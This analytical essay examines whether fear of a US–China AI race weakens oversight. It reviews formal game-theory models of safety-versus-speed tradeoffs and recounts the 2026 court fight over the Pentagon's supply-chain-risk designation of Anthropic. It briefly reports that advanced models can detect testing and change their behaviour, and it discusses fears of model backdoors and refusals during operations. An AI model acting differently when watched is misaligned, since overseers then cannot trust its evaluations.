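If fear of China weakens oversight, it matters whether the fear is accurate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies promoted that fear. According to a New Yorker report the article cites, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to argue against rules.

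Transformer finds little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. The government's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence, or even general AI, and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build superintelligence would require. But some Chinese companies say they are pursuing general AI, and a secret programme would not appear in a public plan. This evidence also does not rule out a military competition, since the Chinese armed forces buy AI too.

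Some people who fear losing control of AI also spread the story of an AI race. Transformer includes Amodei in this group, as well as think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a safety donor that is also Transformer's main funder. This gives Khlaaf and Myers West some grounds for distrusting the field, but it does not show that researchers' fears about the technology are wrong.

Under the trust dilemma, such talk could create the race it describes. Each country's choice depends on what it believes about its rival, so repeated claims that China is racing could persuade Americans to race, and American plans could then persuade China to do the same. There is some evidence of the second step, though it comes from one person's account. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a participant at a conference in Shanghai said this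 made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case. The evidence that companies cited the race to oppose regulation is much stronger than the evidence that their words changed Chinese policy.

### What the replies answer

Advocates of speed reply that a country that holds back alone does not restrain its rival. Senior officials at the National Security Agency made a defensive version of this argument, saying that without Anthropic's Mythos it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The argument is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone. But Katzke and Futerman want restraint that both sides can check, and in their own model racing is the better choice for a country that is sure its rival will race. The argument therefore defeats their proposal only if no reliable agreement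 is possible.

This argument is a weaker answer to Khlaaf and Myers West, because a targeting system that misidentifies vehicles is a liability whatever China builds. But a strict limit could also block a flawed system that is better than what soldiers already have. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard, arguing that AI fails in different and unpredictable ways. That makes sense for a reactor, which no human worker could replace, but a commander who must choose between a program and a tired analyst has to compare the two.

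A more technical objection is that older reliability methods do not suit AI failures. If two valves each fail independently once in 100 uses, both fail together only once in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, so the second adds little protection. Testing has limits too. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all typical of real use. Rendall and colleagues also note that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

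This is a serious problem for Khlaaf and Myers West's proposal, but it doesn't justify using the systems. They would answer that the military should not let a system help choose targets if nobody can measure the risk. If anything, the objection supports people who fear losing control of AI, because it is a reason to fund the alignment and interpretability research that Khlaaf and Myers West largely dismiss.

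Some developers say that if they refused military work, less careful companies would take it. According to Thred, Altman argued that OpenAI's Pentagon deal was safer because it relied on technical blocks more than on legal promises. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that the law may offer little protection, since the government has used existing laws to justify mass surveillance. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter accusing the Pentagon of setting companies against each other to see which would drop its limits first.

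The argument also depends on a careful supplier keeping a careless one out. In January 2026, while the military was still using Claude, Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on classified networks. Defense One (2026) described Grok as willing to create sexually explicit images of children. Anthropic's presence had not kept Grok out, although a careful company may still do its own share of the work more safely. The argument is a reply to people who want developers to boycott the military. Katzke and Futerman address governments, and Khlaaf and Myers West want publicly agreed limits on risk, which would apply to whichever company took the contract.

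## Whether better safety research makes a race safer: the formal models

The argument that military strength and safety research support each other depends on safety research lowering the total risk even while rivals compete. Critics of arms competition argue from the opposite premise, that rivals would cancel much of that gain by going faster. The case for speed depends less on this question, but the formal models are still relevant to it because they show when a lead makes a race safer and when a cautious leader loses to a careless rival. The models give different results, mostly because their assumptions differ about how a race ends and what each side knows.

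### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster is its *s*.

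A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. The leader's choice follows in four steps:

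1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower.
3. The follower therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* is at most *d*/*e*.
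4. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and it holds for any number of teams because only the gap between the top two matters. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With enmity 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.3 it gets by staying behind, which is half the leader's 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster.

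If the leader took more care than this, disaster would become more likely. For example, if it raised its safety to 0.8 at enmity 0.5, the follower would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. The model therefore supports one claim made by advocates of speed, that one team's extra caution can put a less careful team in the lead.

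A larger lead makes disaster less likely because the follower must take a bigger risk to close it. At enmity 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.5 gives none. Dario Amodei's argument for using a lead over China to do safety work has the same structure. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it, whereas real leaders can use theirs to get further ahead or to sell more products.

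Safety research helps in this model if it makes precautions slow developers down less. If a new method halves that slowdown, the follower must give up twice as much safety to gain the same speed, so a gap of 0.3 has the same effect as a gap of 0.6 had before. The chance of disaster then falls from 70 to 40 per cent at enmity 1, and from 40 per cent to zero at enmity 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues express this through a number *µ*. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes *µ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

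| Chance of disaster, by *µ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk of disaster falls as *µ* rises, whatever the teams know about capabilities. It is lowest when they know nothing about them, because teams that discover they are close together cut their precautions to win. Having more teams usually raises the risk. With *µ* at 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two.

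### When safer technology encourages more risk

Some safety research makes an accident less likely without making precautions easier to take. An emergency shutdown system, for example, might stop some disasters no matter how careless the developer was. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this case, but a small change to their model shows what could happen.

Suppose the gap is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5, and a new safeguard stops a tenth of disasters. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.6, the risk would fall from 40 to 36 per cent. But the safeguard also makes it less dangerous for the follower to cut corners. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level to about 0.49, and the risk rises to 46 per cent.

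| Disasters the safeguard stops | Risk at enmity 0.5 if the leader doesn't adjust | Risk at enmity 0.5 after it adjusts | Risk at enmity 1 after it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 10% | 36% | 46% | 63% |
| 20% | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |

At enmity 0.5, the safeguard has to stop more than about 43 per cent of disasters to bring total risk below its starting level. At enmity 1, even a weak safeguard reduces it, because the follower was already prepared to abandon all its precautions and the safeguard cannot lead it to take more risk.

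Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky step less dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled it with two states competing to deploy a new military technology. The states' knowledge of the technology grows over time through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it can build. Once it has learned more, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely.

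In one of their examples, one state is a level ahead and each thinks a rival's victory is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. What the states do depends on how dangerous it is to deploy the most capable version:

- Above a 20 per cent chance of disaster per attempt, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but the leader does not.
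- Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most capable version they have.

Research that cut the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Once the danger is below 17 per cent, further cuts lower the total risk, because the states are already taking every risk open to them. States that are more hostile to each other start taking those risks at higher levels of danger, so safety research is more likely to help. It is most likely to backfire when rivals are only moderately hostile and have so far avoided a technology because it is dangerous.

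Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. The major powers have held back from fielding them, partly for fear that a weapon without human supervision would kill civilians or escalate a crisis. After a modest safety improvement, governments could decide that the weapons were safe enough even though serious risks remained. Researchers might do better to wait until they can share a large improvement, or to work on a weaker weapon that states could choose instead.

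The argument is weaker where a government has already decided to go ahead. If Hegseth's January memorandum leads the Pentagon to deploy imperfectly aligned systems anyway, making them safer should reduce the danger, with little extra risk-taking to offset the gain.

### Whether a lead still helps

Stafford and colleagues' model gives less support to the case for a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins, so a laggard that cannot overtake has no reason to gamble, but in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard with older technology can still win by luck. If the laggard is very hostile to the leader and its technology works fairly well, it gambles, which makes a race with a clear leader more dangerous than a tie. The leader may also deploy sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

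A lead over China would therefore make the race safer if China were only moderately hostile or too far behind for a gamble to succeed. The official American estimate is a lead of six to twelve months, which might not be enough, especially if the Chinese armed forces could deploy AI almost as quickly as the Pentagon.

Stafford and colleagues are wary of advising other countries to widen or narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and would rather reduce enmity. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

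### Subsidies for computing

Governments can try to influence a race with money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled subsidies for computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its performance *p* and its odds of avoiding disaster *s* depend on how much computing it gives to each:

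*p* = *B*·*X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A*·*X*ₛ^*α*·*p*^(−*θ*)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, *α* and *β* measure how quickly each improves with more computing, and *A* and *B* are constants. The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, that threshold is 1. With *θ* at 2, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.71, so an 80 per cent chance of safety falls to 74 per cent. With *θ* at 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance from 80 to about 83 per cent. Safety researchers get more computing in both cases, but when *θ* is 2 the system becomes dangerous faster than they can make it safe.

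A small subsidy to one developer may lower safety because the developer uses it to compete harder. A very large one puts the developer so far ahead that its competitors cannot catch up, so it can afford to spend on safety. In the model, a big enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes. It also gives one company control of the technology, and the model includes no penalty for that.

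Subsidising the more careful developer can make a race less safe. Jensen and colleagues call a developer careful if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. In their model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its competitors usually improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often lowers it.

These results do not cover grants that developers can spend only on safety. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model by Han and others in which rewards for safe development reduce risk under certain conditions. A government that gave developers cheap computing to win a military race could not assume that this would also reduce risk.

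### Pacing and secrecy

In the models discussed so far, competitors mostly had to choose between speed and safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety research advances at its own steady rate and ask whether two firms would wait for it. At any time, each firm can set its speed anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below a rising safety threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

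Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one in Jensen and colleagues' model.) The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the threshold, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a pact to keep pace with safety.
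- Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable, so what each firm expects of the other matters, as in the trust dilemma.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 when safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine tenths of that speed. If the hazard is 0.3, the firms are therefore certain to race when safety research is slower, but constant racing is no longer stable when it is faster. They lose less by waiting in the faster case because safety soon catches up.

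The same model also contains a form of risk compensation. With *g* at 0.5, if researchers cut the hazard above the threshold from 1.1 to 0.4 but do not raise the threshold any faster, the firms go from a position where they can pace to one where they must race. The effect of safety research therefore depends on whether it raises the level of capability that developers can reach safely or only makes it less dangerous to exceed that level.

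Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can keep a new model hidden for a period *L*, it can race without its rival noticing and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the hazard is moderate, pacing can last only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this result. But in their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Jensen and colleagues also cite a model in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Openness is more likely to help when competitors can react in time and have something to gain from restraint.

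### Whether a bigger danger restrains anyone

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan assumes that an AI system that goes out of control ruins everyone, whoever deployed it. A player deciding whether to deploy first compares that choice with letting its rival do so. The possible ruin is the same in both cases, so only the prize for winning affects the decision. Players then deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a larger catastrophe does not deter them.

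Tan contrasts this with a model by three RAND researchers in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. The RAND players have not yet begun to race, whereas Tan's players assume that their rival is already racing and will continue. The models therefore differ on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely, in which case the danger does not cancel out.

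Tan's result implies that safety research would cause little risk compensation, because if danger was never holding the players back, reducing it should not make them bolder. Tan lists autonomous weapons as a plausible application, but the model fits only weapons whose failure would be about as bad for everyone, for instance by starting a nuclear war. It does not fit a drone that attacks its own side, which mainly harms the army that fielded it.

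### More competitors and a calibrated race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. They also find a critical market size beyond which firms race even though each expects a loss from succeeding. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the industry is above or below that critical size.

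*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most numerically detailed of these models. It follows three developers from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing to devote to making its AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three.

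In Gan's model, racing developers cover this stretch in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing into capability research, and set the strength of the competition to match that share. The 69 months and the 6 per cent follow from these inputs and from further assumptions about how quickly safety research works.

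Gan's model directly estimates risk compensation. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and developers did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model they do speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. For larger improvements too, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. This loss is substantial, but safety research still lowers the total risk. In Gan's model, developers are already racing and adjust their speed gradually, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, states can switch from waiting to deploying.

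Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every developer had to put 25 per cent of its computing into safety instead of 5 per cent, racing developers would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking computing away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to about 54 per cent. If a common rule also limited their speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

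Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three developers adopts the rule's pace alone, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

These results depend on the starting risk. Gan also tried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule reduced to about 4 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the behaviour of developers who put half of their computing into research. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely therefore has little reason to rely on the model's figures.

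### Companies, states and what nobody has measured

Profit-based models fit companies better than states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a defence ministry does not earn more each month because its AI is slightly better. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, and one of Gan's results depends heavily on this omission. Gan finds that if developers published every discovery immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But armed forces are unlikely to publish the discoveries that make their weapons better than an enemy's.

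Companies can also agree to share the gains from winning. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would halve. With a gap of 0.3 and an initial enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 per cent. A state could hardly give away half of a military advantage, but it could share civilian benefits in the same way, and Amodei has proposed something similar for democracies.

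Enmity is easier to apply to states, and Stafford and colleagues designed their model for states. They expect Britain would take few risks to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might take many. Their main results also hold when an accident harms mostly the state that caused it. Their example is American military aviation, which changed rapidly during the Second World War while accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

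The assumption that a race has a single finish line fits military purchases less well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team builds its AI, which resembles a race to superintelligence. Armies buy drones and targeting software every year, and an army that is second can still field them. For most of what the Pentagon wants to buy, being first is therefore worth less than these models assume, and the pressure to cut corners is weaker. A breakthrough in cyber operations might come closer to a finish line.

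The formal models also assume that each competitor chooses its own speed and precautions. In military AI, different organisations make those choices. The Pentagon sets the deadline, a company trains the AI system, and a commander decides how to use it. The commander might take more risks because the system is safer, even if the company does not. None of the formal models includes all three decision-makers.

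Most of the models also assume that making AI safer slows development, which supporters of mutual reinforcement dispute. Jensen and colleagues' model can represent their view through the value of *θ*. If a system must be safe to work well, as buyers of self-driving cars might insist, *θ* is low or even negative and the conflict largely disappears. *θ* could also be low for the reliability of weapons but much higher for alignment, since a dangerous model may perform very well until something goes wrong.

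Nobody has measured *θ* for a frontier model or a weapon. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with computing on some tests, but say that researchers have studied this far less than performance. Stafford and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the argument, and Gan's key inputs are a forecasting group's judgements. None of the models estimates how hostile the United States and China are, meaning how much risk of a shared disaster each would accept to stop the other from winning. The models also do not test whether a real advance in AI safety has led a developer or an army to deploy a system sooner.

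## Whether a developer can hold to its limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the formal models, competitors choose their own precautions, but in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, one of its suppliers, drop two of its limits. The dispute bears on all three views. Critics of arms competition expect a developer under military pressure either to give up its limits or to be replaced by a less careful company. The view that military strength and safety research support each other depends on armed forces valuing a supplier's frankness about what its model cannot safely do. Advocates of speed need only show that the military can replace a supplier that refuses.

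### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic was already a military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size.

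Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. They let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), to develop weapons. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth extended to all AI contracts in his January memorandum. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei then exchanged emails and draft terms with the Pentagon's Emil Michael for three months.

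Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but it would make the legal concern about surveillance more pressing. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

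At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

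At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one of the formal determinations only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

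Civilian agencies also acted quickly. The NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter, paused work that used Claude and sent the company stop-work orders. If those orders covered the filter project, then the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons interrupted research on keeping nuclear knowledge from terrorists.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the statutes assign challenges to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during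 a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The final rulings split the same way.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
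| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why Hegseth acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin started with the Pentagon's own explanation, a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, or see what soldiers ask it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

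The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk rose as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before imposing the penalty. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The appeals court saw the case as an ordinary contract dispute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during years of public advocacy, had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits, and had excluded Anthropic only when it refused a term the department considered essential.

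Both courts could be right about the statutes, because Congress worded them differently. Their accounts of Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. The majority relied on the years in which Anthropic's advocacy had not harmed the relationship, while Lin relied on the two years in which its usage limits had not harmed it. By late February 2026, the Pentagon had demanded a new term and Amodei had publicly refused it, so the timing fits both accounts. Michael's repeated complaints about the press favour Lin's. But Hegseth had said at the February meeting that he would make the designation if Anthropic did not sign. That favours the majority's account because it came before Amodei's public refusal, although newspapers had already reported some of the dispute by then.

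### How a refusal became a supply chain risk

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the model functions. If the military depends on the model, a refusal could deny it that function when it is needed. The law therefore covers the training, even though Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". RedState reports that he considered such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, because the company openly builds the restrictions in.

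By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

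The evidence of past failures was thin. It consisted of two incidents, and Claude did not stop working during combat in either. In the first, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second concerned a military operation that press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

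The majority did not need such a case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The concern makes more sense for future models than for those already in use. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them, but it could train its next model to refuse the same tasks. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it and would probably notice a blanket refusal, but it might miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

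This reasoning covers too many companies. National Law Review points out that a software firm able to cut off a customer for non-payment could also "deny" the government a function, and that a firm that sends out routine updates could "manipulate" its product. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is standard safety work among AI developers. On the majority's reading, a Secretary of War could treat that work as grounds for excluding any company whose refusals inconvenienced him, and ignore it at other companies.

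Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, and Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

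Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its supporters at the earlier stage included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the FASCSA designation remains in force.

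### Exceptions to the ban

The government kept using Anthropic's products while government lawyers defended the designation. The clearest example is the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before the restricted release in April, and Amodei discussed it with White House officials on 17 April. Lin cited press reports that, around the same time, the NSA and NASA began deploying the model and the White House budget office prepared rules for wider use. The NSA then tested Mythos against foreign networks. Lin observed that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

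Michael offered a public explanation in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair flaws in software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. Whether that is convincing depends on which danger he meant. An analyst whose model refuses to look for a software flaw loses some time and can try another tool, but people may die if a model refuses during a missile attack. The NSA's work is therefore compatible with a fear of refusals, but not with the fear in Michael's March memorandum that Anthropic might hide backdoors in its models. An agency with that fear would hardly use one of those models to probe its most sensitive targets.

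The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Hegseth had declared an urgent need to act against Anthropic but had told the company to keep supplying the military for up to six months. Anthropic told the court that this was a contradiction. The Pentagon can answer that removing software from working systems in wartime is also dangerous, and that a careful military would plan the withdrawal. By November, Michael said that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which did not rule out use by the NSA.

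Enforcement against contractors was uneven. The Air Force sent its contractors an order on the ban, then suspended the order about a month later. By 19 October, more than seven months after the designation, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which Steptoe considers necessary for the ban to apply broadly. Contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, and many can keep using it in work unrelated to the military. Some may drop it anyway, because separating the two kinds of work costs more than changing suppliers.

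### Why a military would refuse such a supplier

Commanders plan operations assuming that their equipment will do what it did in training. A model that rarely refuses requests can still upset those plans if a system uses it often. Suppose a system sends a model 200 requests during an operation, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being refused. The chance of at least one refusal is about 18 per cent, and the officer in charge may not know in advance which request will fail.

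Michael's account of the negotiations adds to the worry. In a court declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Nobody can make that call during a missile attack. Even in a slower crisis, the requirement would give a company executive a say in a military decision. Katsas also made the constitutional point that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks of a new technology, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

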